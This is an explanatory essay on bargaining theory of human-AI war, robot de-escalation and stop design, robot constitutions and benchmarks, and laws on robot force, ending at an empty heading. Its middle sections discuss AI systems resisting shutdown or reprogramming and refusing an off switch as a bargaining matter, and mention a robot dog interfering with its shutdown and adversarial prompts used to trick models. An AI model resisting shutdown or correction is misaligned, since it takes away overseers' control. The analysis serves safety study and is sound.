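War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents rational leaders from reaching such an agreement.

Suppose that the prize is worth 1, that A would win a war with probability 0.7, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. The winner takes everything. The expected values of war are:

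- For A: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6
- For B: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

Any split that gives A more than 0.6 and less than 0.8 is better for both sides than fighting. If A receives 0.7, for example, B receives 0.3, and each is 0.1 better off than it could expect to be after a war. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the range is wider when war would be more destructive.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks most disputes meet the second condition, because the sides can add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues that even when the prize can't be divided, the underlying problem is trust. Two sides could draw lots for a throne, for instance, but the loser might fight anyway.

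**Private information** can eliminate the range. If A believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning and B believes its own chance is 0.6, A demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. They could compare what they know, but each gets a better deal by appearing stronger, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Proving its strength may also put a side at a disadvantage. According to Fearon, Japan could not convince Russia of its army's strength before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made victory less likely.

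**Shifting power** can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 this year but will fall to 0.2 next year, and the prize is worth 1 in each year. The winner of a war this year takes the prize in both years, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting, once.

- If A fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- If A waits, B can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year B has to offer only 0.1, since A would then expect no more than that from fighting (0.2 − 0.1). A's total is at most 1.1.

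A therefore attacks, even if B offers it everything this year. Both would prefer a binding agreement that gave A 0.7 of the prize each year. A would receive 1.4 in total and B would receive 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 B expects from war. But no one can make B keep the agreement once it is stronger. Fearon points out that A does not need to fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept next year is bad enough to make it attack now. A smaller shift would be less dangerous. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, waiting could be worth up to 1.4 to A, and the two sides could make a deal.

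A first-strike advantage creates another problem of trust. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does, and that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 0.10 of what is at stake. A will hold back only for a share of 0.75 or more. B expects 0.35 from striking first, so it will leave A no more than 0.65, and no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars, but it shrinks the range of possible deals and so makes other disagreements harder to settle.

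These models show when war is possible, but they don't predict that it will happen. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is close to random.

### Would people and AI systems reach a deal?

Goldstein argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail between people and AI systems. Scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting who would win a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The two sides may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Many people doubt that AI could ever be an independent opponent, and they might consider themselves certain to win. In the first example, people who put their chance of winning at 1 would demand 0.9 of the prize. If the AI system really had a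 0.3 chance of winning, it would expect 0.2 from war and reject the remaining 0.1.

He also expects power to shift quickly. AI systems improve when companies give them more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI that helps to design its successors could speed this up. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it could not count on people to honour what they promised in return.

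A war between people and AI could also be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious boundaries such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, which each side expects the other to respect. An AI system may have no cities or civilians that people could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too.

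Robots may make some of these problems easier. Goldstein suggests that AI systems with physical bodies would find it easier to agree with people on limits to weapons, since both sides would have bodies to lose. People could also judge the strength of a robot army more easily than that of software on a server, because they could count the robots and watch them move. But the army would also give the AI system more ways to hurt people.

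Goldstein's analysis covers only AI systems whose power is roughly comparable to people's. A commenter on his LessWrong summary of the paper compares AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate, and writes that bargaining with humans would be a small part of an ant's survival problem. A large gap in strength matters in Fearon's model because the stronger side can demand more. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1% of the prize's value by fighting, it would demand at least 98.9% of the prize. The two sides might still reach a deal, but one that left humanity with about 1% of the world's resources could itself be a catastrophe.

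It is also doubtful that AI systems would form one side. Models built by rival companies or armies may have no more in common with each other than with people, and many could fight for the humans who run them. Goldstein replies that his analysis would also apply to a single powerful system, a swarm of copies or a guerrilla movement. His reply shows that an AI side could take many forms, but it does not show that most AI systems would join it.

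### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI system as a company's property. Suppose a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The owner has a strong reason to switch off or reprogram the first system, and that system has a reason to resist. The threat of legal punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

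This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In an invented example, peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack 1, while a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

A legal right not to be shut down would probably not solve this. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and the right would benefit AI systems only at people's expense. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue. But they could make many small deals that courts can enforce, such as computing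 power in return for a cure for a disease. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and both would lose the gains from future deals if they went to war.

If trade adds 5 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 8, twice as much as a successful surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore gives both sides a good reason to keep an existing peace, but they could still fight out of mutual fear. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

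The strongest objection to giving AI systems contract rights is that trade could cause the shift in power that makes war likely. An AI system that earned computing power through trade could use it to become more capable, which is why Goldstein's paper on war recommends limits on the growth of AI capabilities. Without such limits, a contract right might keep the peace for several years but leave people in a worse position when that peace broke down.

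AI systems may also stop needing human workers. Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to reply that even if AI were better than people at everything, its time might be so valuable that it would pay people to do the less important jobs. This shows that trade could continue, but not that an AI system would prefer trade to theft. If human work brought it 5 a year and the land and electricity that people use were worth 50, comparative advantage would not protect people. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system far stronger than humanity might need nothing from people.

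Engineers can copy an AI system in moments, and Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one rights-holder from another. Legislators could also repeal the rights, so a promise to respect them has some of the same weakness as a promise never to use the off switch. Continuing profits from trade would give people a reason to keep that promise, but the companies that own the systems would lose control of valuable property. Salib and Goldstein say that these rights would not solve every problem.

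### What a robot force would need

Robots need electricity, spare parts and factories, and for now people control all of these. Vermeer and colleagues note that the world's robots far outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce, but this count combines driverless cars, drones and other mobile robots, so it is a poor guide to how many could fight.

Access to chargers would limit a robot force more than the amount of electricity it needed. Suppose a humanoid runs for two hours and takes two hours to recharge. Keeping 10,000 of them on the streets would require 20,000 robots, or a large stock of spare batteries and someone to change them. If each active robot used 200 watts, the 10,000 would need an average of only about 2 megawatts, not counting charging losses, and that is very little for a city. But the robots would have to keep returning to chargers that people could disconnect.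 Even the Ukrainian robot that reportedly held off a Russian advance had to leave its position regularly to recharge.

A robot force that lost 5% of its machines each day to combat and breakdowns would have only about 21% left after 30 days without replacements. A force of 10,000 would need 500 new robots a day to maintain its size, along with the motors, chips and batteries to build them.

An AI system might take over a factory's computers, as the agents did in RAND's exercise, but it would still need someone to deliver materials and fix jammed machines. Robots cannot yet do most of this work on their own, and the LLMs that Berman and colleagues tested usually failed at simple kitchen tasks when controlling a robot arm directly. For now, an AI system at war with humanity would have to pay, deceive or threaten people to get them to maintain its robots.

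These limits would do little to stop a hijacked fleet, which could cause most of its damage on a single battery charge. They would also be a weak defence against people who had seized a government, because they would control the power grid and could order workers to keep the factories running. The limits matter most in a war between AI systems and humanity as a whole. Even then, an AI system might not rely on robots, since Salib and Goldstein also expect AGI to be capable of cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

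People could lose some control over supplies as robots take over more repair and factory work. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after an attack there might be too few trained people left to restore essential services. Cutting off the robots' electricity could also cut off power to homes and hospitals. Before taking emergency measures, participants in RAND's exercise wanted to know how much harm those measures would do.

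## How can robots be designed so that conflicts do not escalate?

Most conflicts with robots start small, and designers can do a lot to end them early, long before anyone considers a last resort such as cutting the power to homes and hospitals to stop a robot. They can start with how a robot behaves when it meets somebody on a pavement.

### Manners and warnings

In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov describe how a food-delivery robot in Berkeley, California, suddenly accelerated and bumped into Shumailov as he tried to walk past it. It kept doing so whichever way he moved, until he stepped off the pavement. The face on its screen smiled the whole time. He compares the encounter to meeting an aggressive stray dog, and says he had to fight down an urge to defend himself. This is one person's account, and a navigation fault could easily explain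 the robot's behaviour. But he had no way to signal that he felt threatened, or to tell what the robot would do next.

People and animals avoid many fights by signalling early. A dog that growls before it bites gives the other side time to back off. Anderson and Shumailov don't set out a fixed sequence of warnings for robots, but their suggestions can be arranged as one:

1. The robot shows what it is about to do while there is still room to react, for example by slowing down early.
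2. If the person does not move, the robot gives way.
3. If it touches somebody, it stops and apologises.
4. If it cannot resolve the situation, a remote operator takes over.
5. If the person makes an agreed hand sign, it backs off.

Anderson and Shumailov suggest the hand sign because software still has trouble recognising aggression or distress from a distance. It would give a frightened pedestrian an alternative to kicking the robot. It would also be easy to abuse, since a prankster could use it to herd a robot down the street. A remote operator in a call centre can sort out a collision on a pavement, but reacts too slowly to rescue a car in traffic.

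Giving way can itself annoy people. Waymo's cars have reportedly waited so long to turn across traffic that they angered the drivers behind them.

A warning is more likely to provoke someone when it sounds like an order, or when the person cannot comply. The delivery robots in Seoul used a car horn to get pedestrians to move, but someone with a pram on a narrow pavement may have no room to do so. The message "I am stopping" only describes the robot's own movement. If the robot says "Step back", some people will test it, because it probably can't enforce the order. A siren could even reward curious children, like those in the Japanese shopping centre.

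These are arguments, and neither Anderson and Shumailov's anecdote nor the Seoul fieldwork compares different warnings. The most suitable warning may also vary by country, because acceptable distances between strangers do. That complicates the search for shared signals that Zhu and colleagues call for.

### Speed, and a safe way to stop

If signals fail, a slower robot leaves more time to avoid a collision. Suppose a robot takes half a second to detect a person and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, it travels 1 metre before braking and another metre while braking. At 1 m/s, it stops within 0.75 metres, and if it hits someone before braking, it has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 m/s.

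Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a machine endangers nobody. An industrial arm on a fixed base is usually in a safe state when it is stationary and has no power. The emergency stop cuts power to the motors, and springs close the brakes, which hold the arm in place. It may still trap a hand it was already pressing against a table, but it will not start a new movement.

A two-legged humanoid falls if it loses power, because its motors must keep correcting its balance. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, an IEEE study group report, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. Nearly all models have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. Prather and Keller warn that such a machine could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it after a serious failure. If the average humanoid's centre of mass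 dropped 0.8 m, the fall would release more than twice as much energy as a fall by the smaller G1.

In a fight, people are likely to be close enough for a robot to fall on them when its power is cut. The shop employee in Saratov stopped a small humanoid during a scuffle by pressing the power button on its back. Switching off a 66 kg robot in the same way could have made it fall on the people trying to hold it.

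A humanoid therefore needs a controlled stop, in which it finishes its step, puts both feet down, lowers itself into a crouch and only then switches off its motors. This takes time and works only while the sensors, motors and balance software function. If a knee motor fails, the robot may be unable to stop safely, and the only protection is then to keep people further away than the robot is tall.

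*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one attempt to build such a stop. A Unitree G1 moved small cubes between two points along a conveyor, in a partly enclosed space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. To stop the robot, a safety-rated controller sent it a message, in place of the relays that would normally cut the power. This avoids dropping the robot, but the robot's own computer has to receive the message and act on it, whereas a power cut works even if that computer has crashed.

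### ISO 25785-1

The existing standards were poorly suited to robots that balance actively. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, a notice about a proposed new standard, explains that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude these robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not apply in industry.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO's summary of the draft, it covers legged, wheeled and other industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This wording implies that losing power can make these robots dangerous, whereas cutting power is how a fixed arm is made safe. The draft covers all significant hazards in normal use and in misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which might include a worker shoving the robot. The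 summary does not specify how the robots should stop. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate them into specific workplaces.

The standard should be ready around the middle of 2028. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. By June 2026 the draft had reached committee review and still needed a wider vote and final approval.

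Even then, it will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It would not cover the humanoids that struck children at Chinese shows, because the public was there and perhaps also because operators were in full control of the robots' movement. The revised ISO 13482, which ISO lists as a final draft awaiting approval, is more relevant to robots in shops and homes. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people.

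### A stop that does not depend on the AI model

An AI model that directs a robot should not be the only thing that can stop it, partly because the model may respond too slowly. A robot walking at 1 m/s would cover 5 to 15 metres in the time that the LLMs tested by Berman and colleagues usually needed to respond to an image.

A second reason is that the same mistake can defeat both functions. A model that mistakes a person for a clear path will send the robot forward and will not stop it. Suppose the model makes this mistake in 1 of 100 encounters, and a separate sensor and stop circuit fails in 1 of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in one of a million encounters. If the sensor's signal has to pass through the model, and the model discards the signal whenever it has misread the scene, the robot fails to stop in 1 of 100.

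Deliberate interference is another danger. If the stop runs through the model, a hacker who gains control of the model also controls the stop. Palisade Research's robot dog shows that a model may also interfere with a shutdown without being hacked. In the off-switch game, a robot defers to the person at the switch only if it has the right beliefs about them, whereas a stop on a separate circuit works regardless of the model's beliefs.

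*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of the camera and bumper on a Pepper robot intended for a public library. Only the bumper was part of a safety function. Another test in the same project suggests why, since a park-cleaning robot's visual detection missed the leg of a charcoal grill. But a bumper reacts only once the robot has touched something, so it suits slow, light machines.

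Cameras and AI models can still help robots stop earlier. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and had it resume work once the area was clear. They work for Google and give no failure rate for that demonstration. Robots can also be too cautious. *LEASH* (2026) found that some models proceed smoothly in simulation but hesitate too much around real people. Its remedy for unsafe behaviour is a separate safety layer that works with nearly any model.

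A humanoid's stop function can never be fully separated from the rest of its software, because a controlled stop needs the balance software. Designers can still keep the slow, general-purpose model out of the stop circuit and use a simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly.

Robots that are easy to stop are also easy for troublemakers to disrupt. Anderson and Shumailov describe "stress jamming", in which somebody fills a place with images that confuse machine vision, forcing robots into their most cautious mode. A delivery robot that halts on a pavement does little harm, but a street full of halted self-driving cars could block an ambulance.

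### Robot constitutions

Speed limits and stop circuits are not enough to keep a robot from handing a knife to a toddler. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) addressed such judgements by giving AI models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that the model reads before each request. Asimov's three laws are a short example, but the team at Google DeepMind wanted longer lists drawn from everyday situations.

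Researchers began with pictures of homes and offices taken by robots and by people with head-mounted cameras. An AI model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it to the picture. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", and another was "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans". Software merged the rules and removed overlaps. In some versions, it also looked for a situation in which a rule would fail and amended the rule to cover it.

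The same process supplied questions for a test called ASIMOV, which also draws on injury reports from American hospitals. A model reads a scene and an instruction and decides whether the instruction breaks the constitution. Its score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements. In an "adversarial" version, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad but to keep following its constitution. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

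| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal conditions, even the best constitution added only about four percentage points. The gains were larger in the adversarial version, but that comparison was biased in favour of constitutions because, without one, the model had to judge whether an instruction was desirable, and the prompt had reversed that judgement. A real attacker would also be unlikely to remind the model to obey its rules, as the prompt did. Amendments did not always help, and ten rounds of them lowered the average for Asimov's laws to 67.7%. The highest-scoring constitution was almost 300,000 characters long, too long for most people to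 check and slow for a robot to process.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a checker. They gave it seven harmful driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, that researchers in an earlier study had tricked a model into producing. The checker caught all seven when given the best constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. Having a second model check the commands may therefore have mattered more than the rules. The team proposes a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, but has not built one.

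Rules can also forbid harmless or necessary actions. In a live demonstration, the checker forbade someone to cut a banana because the banana was fragile. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which could stop it from leaving a room during an attack.

### What the newer ASIMOV tests measure

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. Three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the danger was 74%. Accuracy on video was lower still, by 40% for GPT-5.

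Two other parts of the test bear more directly on conflict. In the videos, the models had to name the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. In the images, the models had to respect a stated physical limit, for example by pointing only to objects light enough for the robot to lift. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These scores date from September 2025, and newer models may well do better. But Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower, and these are the most likely to run on the robot itself.

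Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. It tests a model that plans a task and sends commands to a second model, which moves the robot. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Neither Parada nor Hansen and Xu give scores for it. Hansen and Xu report only that the new model beat its rivals on two other safety tests.

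Asking for help is a useful skill in a conflict, but the tests provide little evidence about fights because most of the published examples concern accidents and household hazards, with nobody attacking the robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which reviews current robot tests, finds that they lack sudden faults and disturbances, which would include a shove, and do not measure the whole delay from danger to response on real robots. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) is somewhat more relevant. Its test includes the options of refusing a task, adding safety conditions, recovering from a failure and calling a person, and the expected response to continuing damage is to call a person. By that standard, a robot under attack should call its operator, but it still needs to do something in the meantime.

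### Submit, retreat or push back

Suppose a wheeled robot with a short arm is carrying insulin to a man who has enough for two more days, and a stranger grabs its box.

If the robot submits, it stops, keeps the lid locked and alerts its operator. The stranger breaks the lid and takes the insulin. The company loses property, and the patient has to wait for another delivery, but the robot injures nobody. Submitting is also the safest policy if the software has misunderstood the situation, for example if the stranger is only dragging the robot off a wheelchair ramp.

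If the robot retreats, it pulls away at walking pace along a clear path, because reversing in a hurry can make it hit a bystander or roll into traffic. Retreating may save the insulin, though fleeing did not increase deliveries in Chiu and colleagues' simulation. A better idea, from Brščić and colleagues, was to move the shopping-centre robot towards adults when children seemed likely to abuse it.

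If the robot uses limited force, it pushes the stranger's hand away. Even a push within the force limits for collaborative robots could knock an unsteady person off a kerb. It could also turn a grab into a fight, and later thieves might bring an accomplice or a weapon such as a hammer.

In a hypothetical case, a successful robbery costs the company $1,000 and an injury costs it $50,000. If the robot submits, the company loses the $1,000 every time. If the robot retreats, it saves the delivery half the time but injures someone in 1 of 500 attempts. If it uses force, it saves the delivery 80% of the time but injures someone in 1 of 50 attempts.

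| Policy | Expected property loss | Expected injury cost | Total per attack | Likely effect on later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Attracts thieves, but gives pranksters little reaction |
| Retreat | $500 | $100 | $600 | Makes theft harder, but may invite a chase |
| Limited force | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | Deters casual thieves, but others may come armed |

On these figures, force is better than submission only if it injures people in fewer than 1.6% of attacks, and better than retreat only if it injures people in fewer than 0.8%.

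Submission could become more expensive than force if people learned that the robots always submit. If attacks then rose from 10 a year to 20, submission would cost $20,000 a year, while using force would cost $12,000 if attacks stayed at 10. This is the best argument for letting a robot use force. But a company may not injure thieves merely because it is cheaper, as *Katko* shows, and it can discourage them in other ways, such as tracking the box, recording the theft, and not putting much of value in one robot.

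The most sensible design for a robot making ordinary deliveries is one that retreats slowly when the way is clear and otherwise submits. A strong lock and heavy wheels can hinder a thief without the robot striking anyone.

The choice is harder if the patient is having a severe allergic reaction and the robot is carrying the adrenaline he needs. The patient could die if the robot submits, and a gentle push might let it through in time to save him. The robot should first announce the emergency, which would persuade most people to let go, although a thief would also learn that the box is worth stealing. Meanwhile, the operator should call an ambulance and send a second dose, because the push might fail too.

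## Which laws and agreements limit the use of force by robots?

Few rules deal specifically with force used by robots. If a delivery robot pushed somebody aside to get adrenaline to a patient, its owner would have to justify the push under the general law on defending others or choosing the lesser evil. Product-safety law is meant to keep the push from injuring anyone, while police and military rules mostly concern weapons and the people who decide to use them.

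### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the first published text). It replaces a 2006 directive written before companies sold machines that learn. The regulation sets goals that a machine must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the EU, and leaves most of the engineering detail to technical standards.

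Several of its requirements matter when a robot meets somebody who is hostile or frightened:

- If a machine can change its own behaviour and act with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and the space it is meant to move in.
- People must be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Control systems must withstand malicious interference that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.
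- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop it from a distance or send it to a safe position.

Such records could help settle arguments about why a robot hit somebody, since none of the news reports on the 2026 incidents cited a command log. Under the regulation, however, they are mainly for national authorities checking whether a product complies. An injured person might need a court's help to see them.

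The regulation's ergonomics requirements come closest to addressing escalation. An autonomous machine should respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and its designers must consider the psychological stress that working near it may cause. The machine should also explain what it is about to do and why, but only to its operators. If a robot speeds up behind a pedestrian in the dark, she is not its operator, so the regulation doesn't clearly entitle her to an explanation.

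The regulation contains nothing about self-defence. A manufacturer could try to define "pushing thieves away" as one of its robot's tasks, but would still have to reduce the risk of injury to anyone the robot touched, including the thief. A device that gave vandals electric shocks would be very hard to reconcile with that duty.

A business takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it changes a machine's hardware or software in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard that requires certain extra protective measures. Unitree blamed a buyer's combat program for the kick in the December 2025 video. A European company that wrote such a program after January 2027 might have to show that the altered robot was safe.

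The regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police use, so it does not cover the robots most likely to use force on purpose.

### China's register and the makers' pledge

In 2026, China introduced an identity register that links each humanoid robot to its records. This would have been useful after the incident in Shaoxing, where news outlets disagreed about who had made the robot. The register resembles Froomkin and Colangelo's proposal for registration numbers on mobile robots. Investigators can use an identity number to find out which robot kicked a child, but registration does not limit how hard the robot can kick or how close to the crowd it may perform.

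In October 2022 six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) voluntarily pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that would make weaponisation harder. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

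No signatory appears to have offered an armed version of its own robot for sale, so the pledge has held in a narrow sense. It has been much less effective after a sale, when a cheap robot can pass through several owners before someone adds a weapon. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back, which observers said resembled a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. The same year, the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower, also on a body that looked like Unitree's.

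Companies that never signed the pledge also compete for military customers. In 2021, Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, let a partner company show one fitted with a rifle. The pledge doesn't cover the armed ground robots in Ukraine either, because their makers designed them for war.

The pledge also doesn't cover a robot's own strength. In Unitree's video, the H2-X kicks in a car door without a weapon, and a kick like that could kill a person. A promise not to attach guns makes it less likely that an argument with a robot will end in a shooting, but the argument can still turn violent.

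### Dallas and San Francisco

American police have killed with a robot that was not designed as a weapon. On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas during a protest against police killings, then took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, officers attached about half a kilogram of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall with Johnson on the other side and set off the charge. This was apparently the first time US police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

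People operated the robot in Dallas remotely and made every decision, so the law treated the explosion as their use of force. The main legal test comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires any force police use to be objectively reasonable in the circumstances. Courts make allowances for officers who must make split-second decisions while someone threatens them.

That allowance is harder to justify when the officers are behind cover and a machine approaches the suspect, because they can wait longer, try again to negotiate or send in something less lethal. Dallas police replied that Johnson had already killed five people, said he wanted to kill more and claimed to have planted bombs, and that any officer who approached him would have been in great danger. Even if they were right, the case supports only a narrow rule and does not show that police may use a robot to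 kill somebody they could safely contain.

A California law passed in 2021 requires police forces to get local politicians' approval for a policy on military-style equipment, including remotely operated ground robots. In San Francisco, a city supervisor proposed wording that would have barred robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced this with wording that allowed officers to use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed the other options.

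The Board of Supervisors approved an amended version by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. It required officers to first try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and allowed only a few senior officers to give the order. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to robots but might use explosives. After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December, banning deadly force by robots and sending the question back to a committee.

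Supporters of the original policy could cite Dallas as an emergency in which the option spared officers a dangerous approach. Opponents feared that police would gradually come to use the option routinely, because sending a robot puts no officer at risk. One attack in Dallas is not enough evidence to tell which effect would be larger. The reversal shows that requiring approval by elected politicians can limit the use of force by robots, although a city remains free to choose the opposite rule.

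The general constitutional test remains the main national limit on American police robots. A 2018 federal rule also forbids anyone to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. State rules vary. In 2015, North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones, but legislators removed a proposed ban on less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, from the same bill.

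International human rights law also limits the use of force by police, and an autonomous weapon would have difficulty meeting these limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that weapons developed to attack soldiers autonomously could end up in policing, where officers may use force only as a last resort when it is absolutely necessary. For example, a sensor that detects a person holding a knife cannot by itself establish that talking to him has failed.

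### US Directive 3000.09

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). "Appropriate" can mean that a person approves every shot, or that a commander decides when and where to activate a weapon that then selects targets itself.

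The directive is also meant to prevent unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects the commander did not intend to hit. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Designers must also protect it against tampering.

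A US military directive requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. One exemption covers weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. To qualify, the weapons must select only "materiel" targets (objects, not people), and an operator must supervise them and be able to stop an attack.

If an uncrewed American patrol boat detected a small drone boat full of explosives coming towards it, its gun could fire without an operator approving that particular shot, and the Navy would not have needed the senior review to develop the gun. The exemption would not apply if the threat were a swimmer with a mine. The rules on human judgement, testing and the law of war apply in both cases.

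This is one of the few official rules that deal directly with a robot defending itself. It also illustrates the difference between safe targeting and restraint. Officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed restraint after losing a drone, but that restraint may disappear if the machine shoots back and kills people on a crewed boat. The word "materiel" gives limited protection because a boat is an object even with sailors aboard.

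The directive's wording may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it to take account of AI's growing abilities. His memo also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, to be "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable". In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive since then, so the 2023 text is the safest guide to the rules but may be out of date.

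The US military's targeting doctrine suggests where policy is heading. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the military revised the unpublished doctrine in April 2026. The new version describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says that faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine's description of future systems, because the official was speaking about present ones.

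Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. Anthropic asked for a contractual assurance that the military would not use its AI in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the AI in any way it considered lawful. According to Broadband Breakfast, he also sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A contract can restrict a customer more firmly than the robot makers' open letter does, but a government can look for another supplier.

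### The Geneva talks

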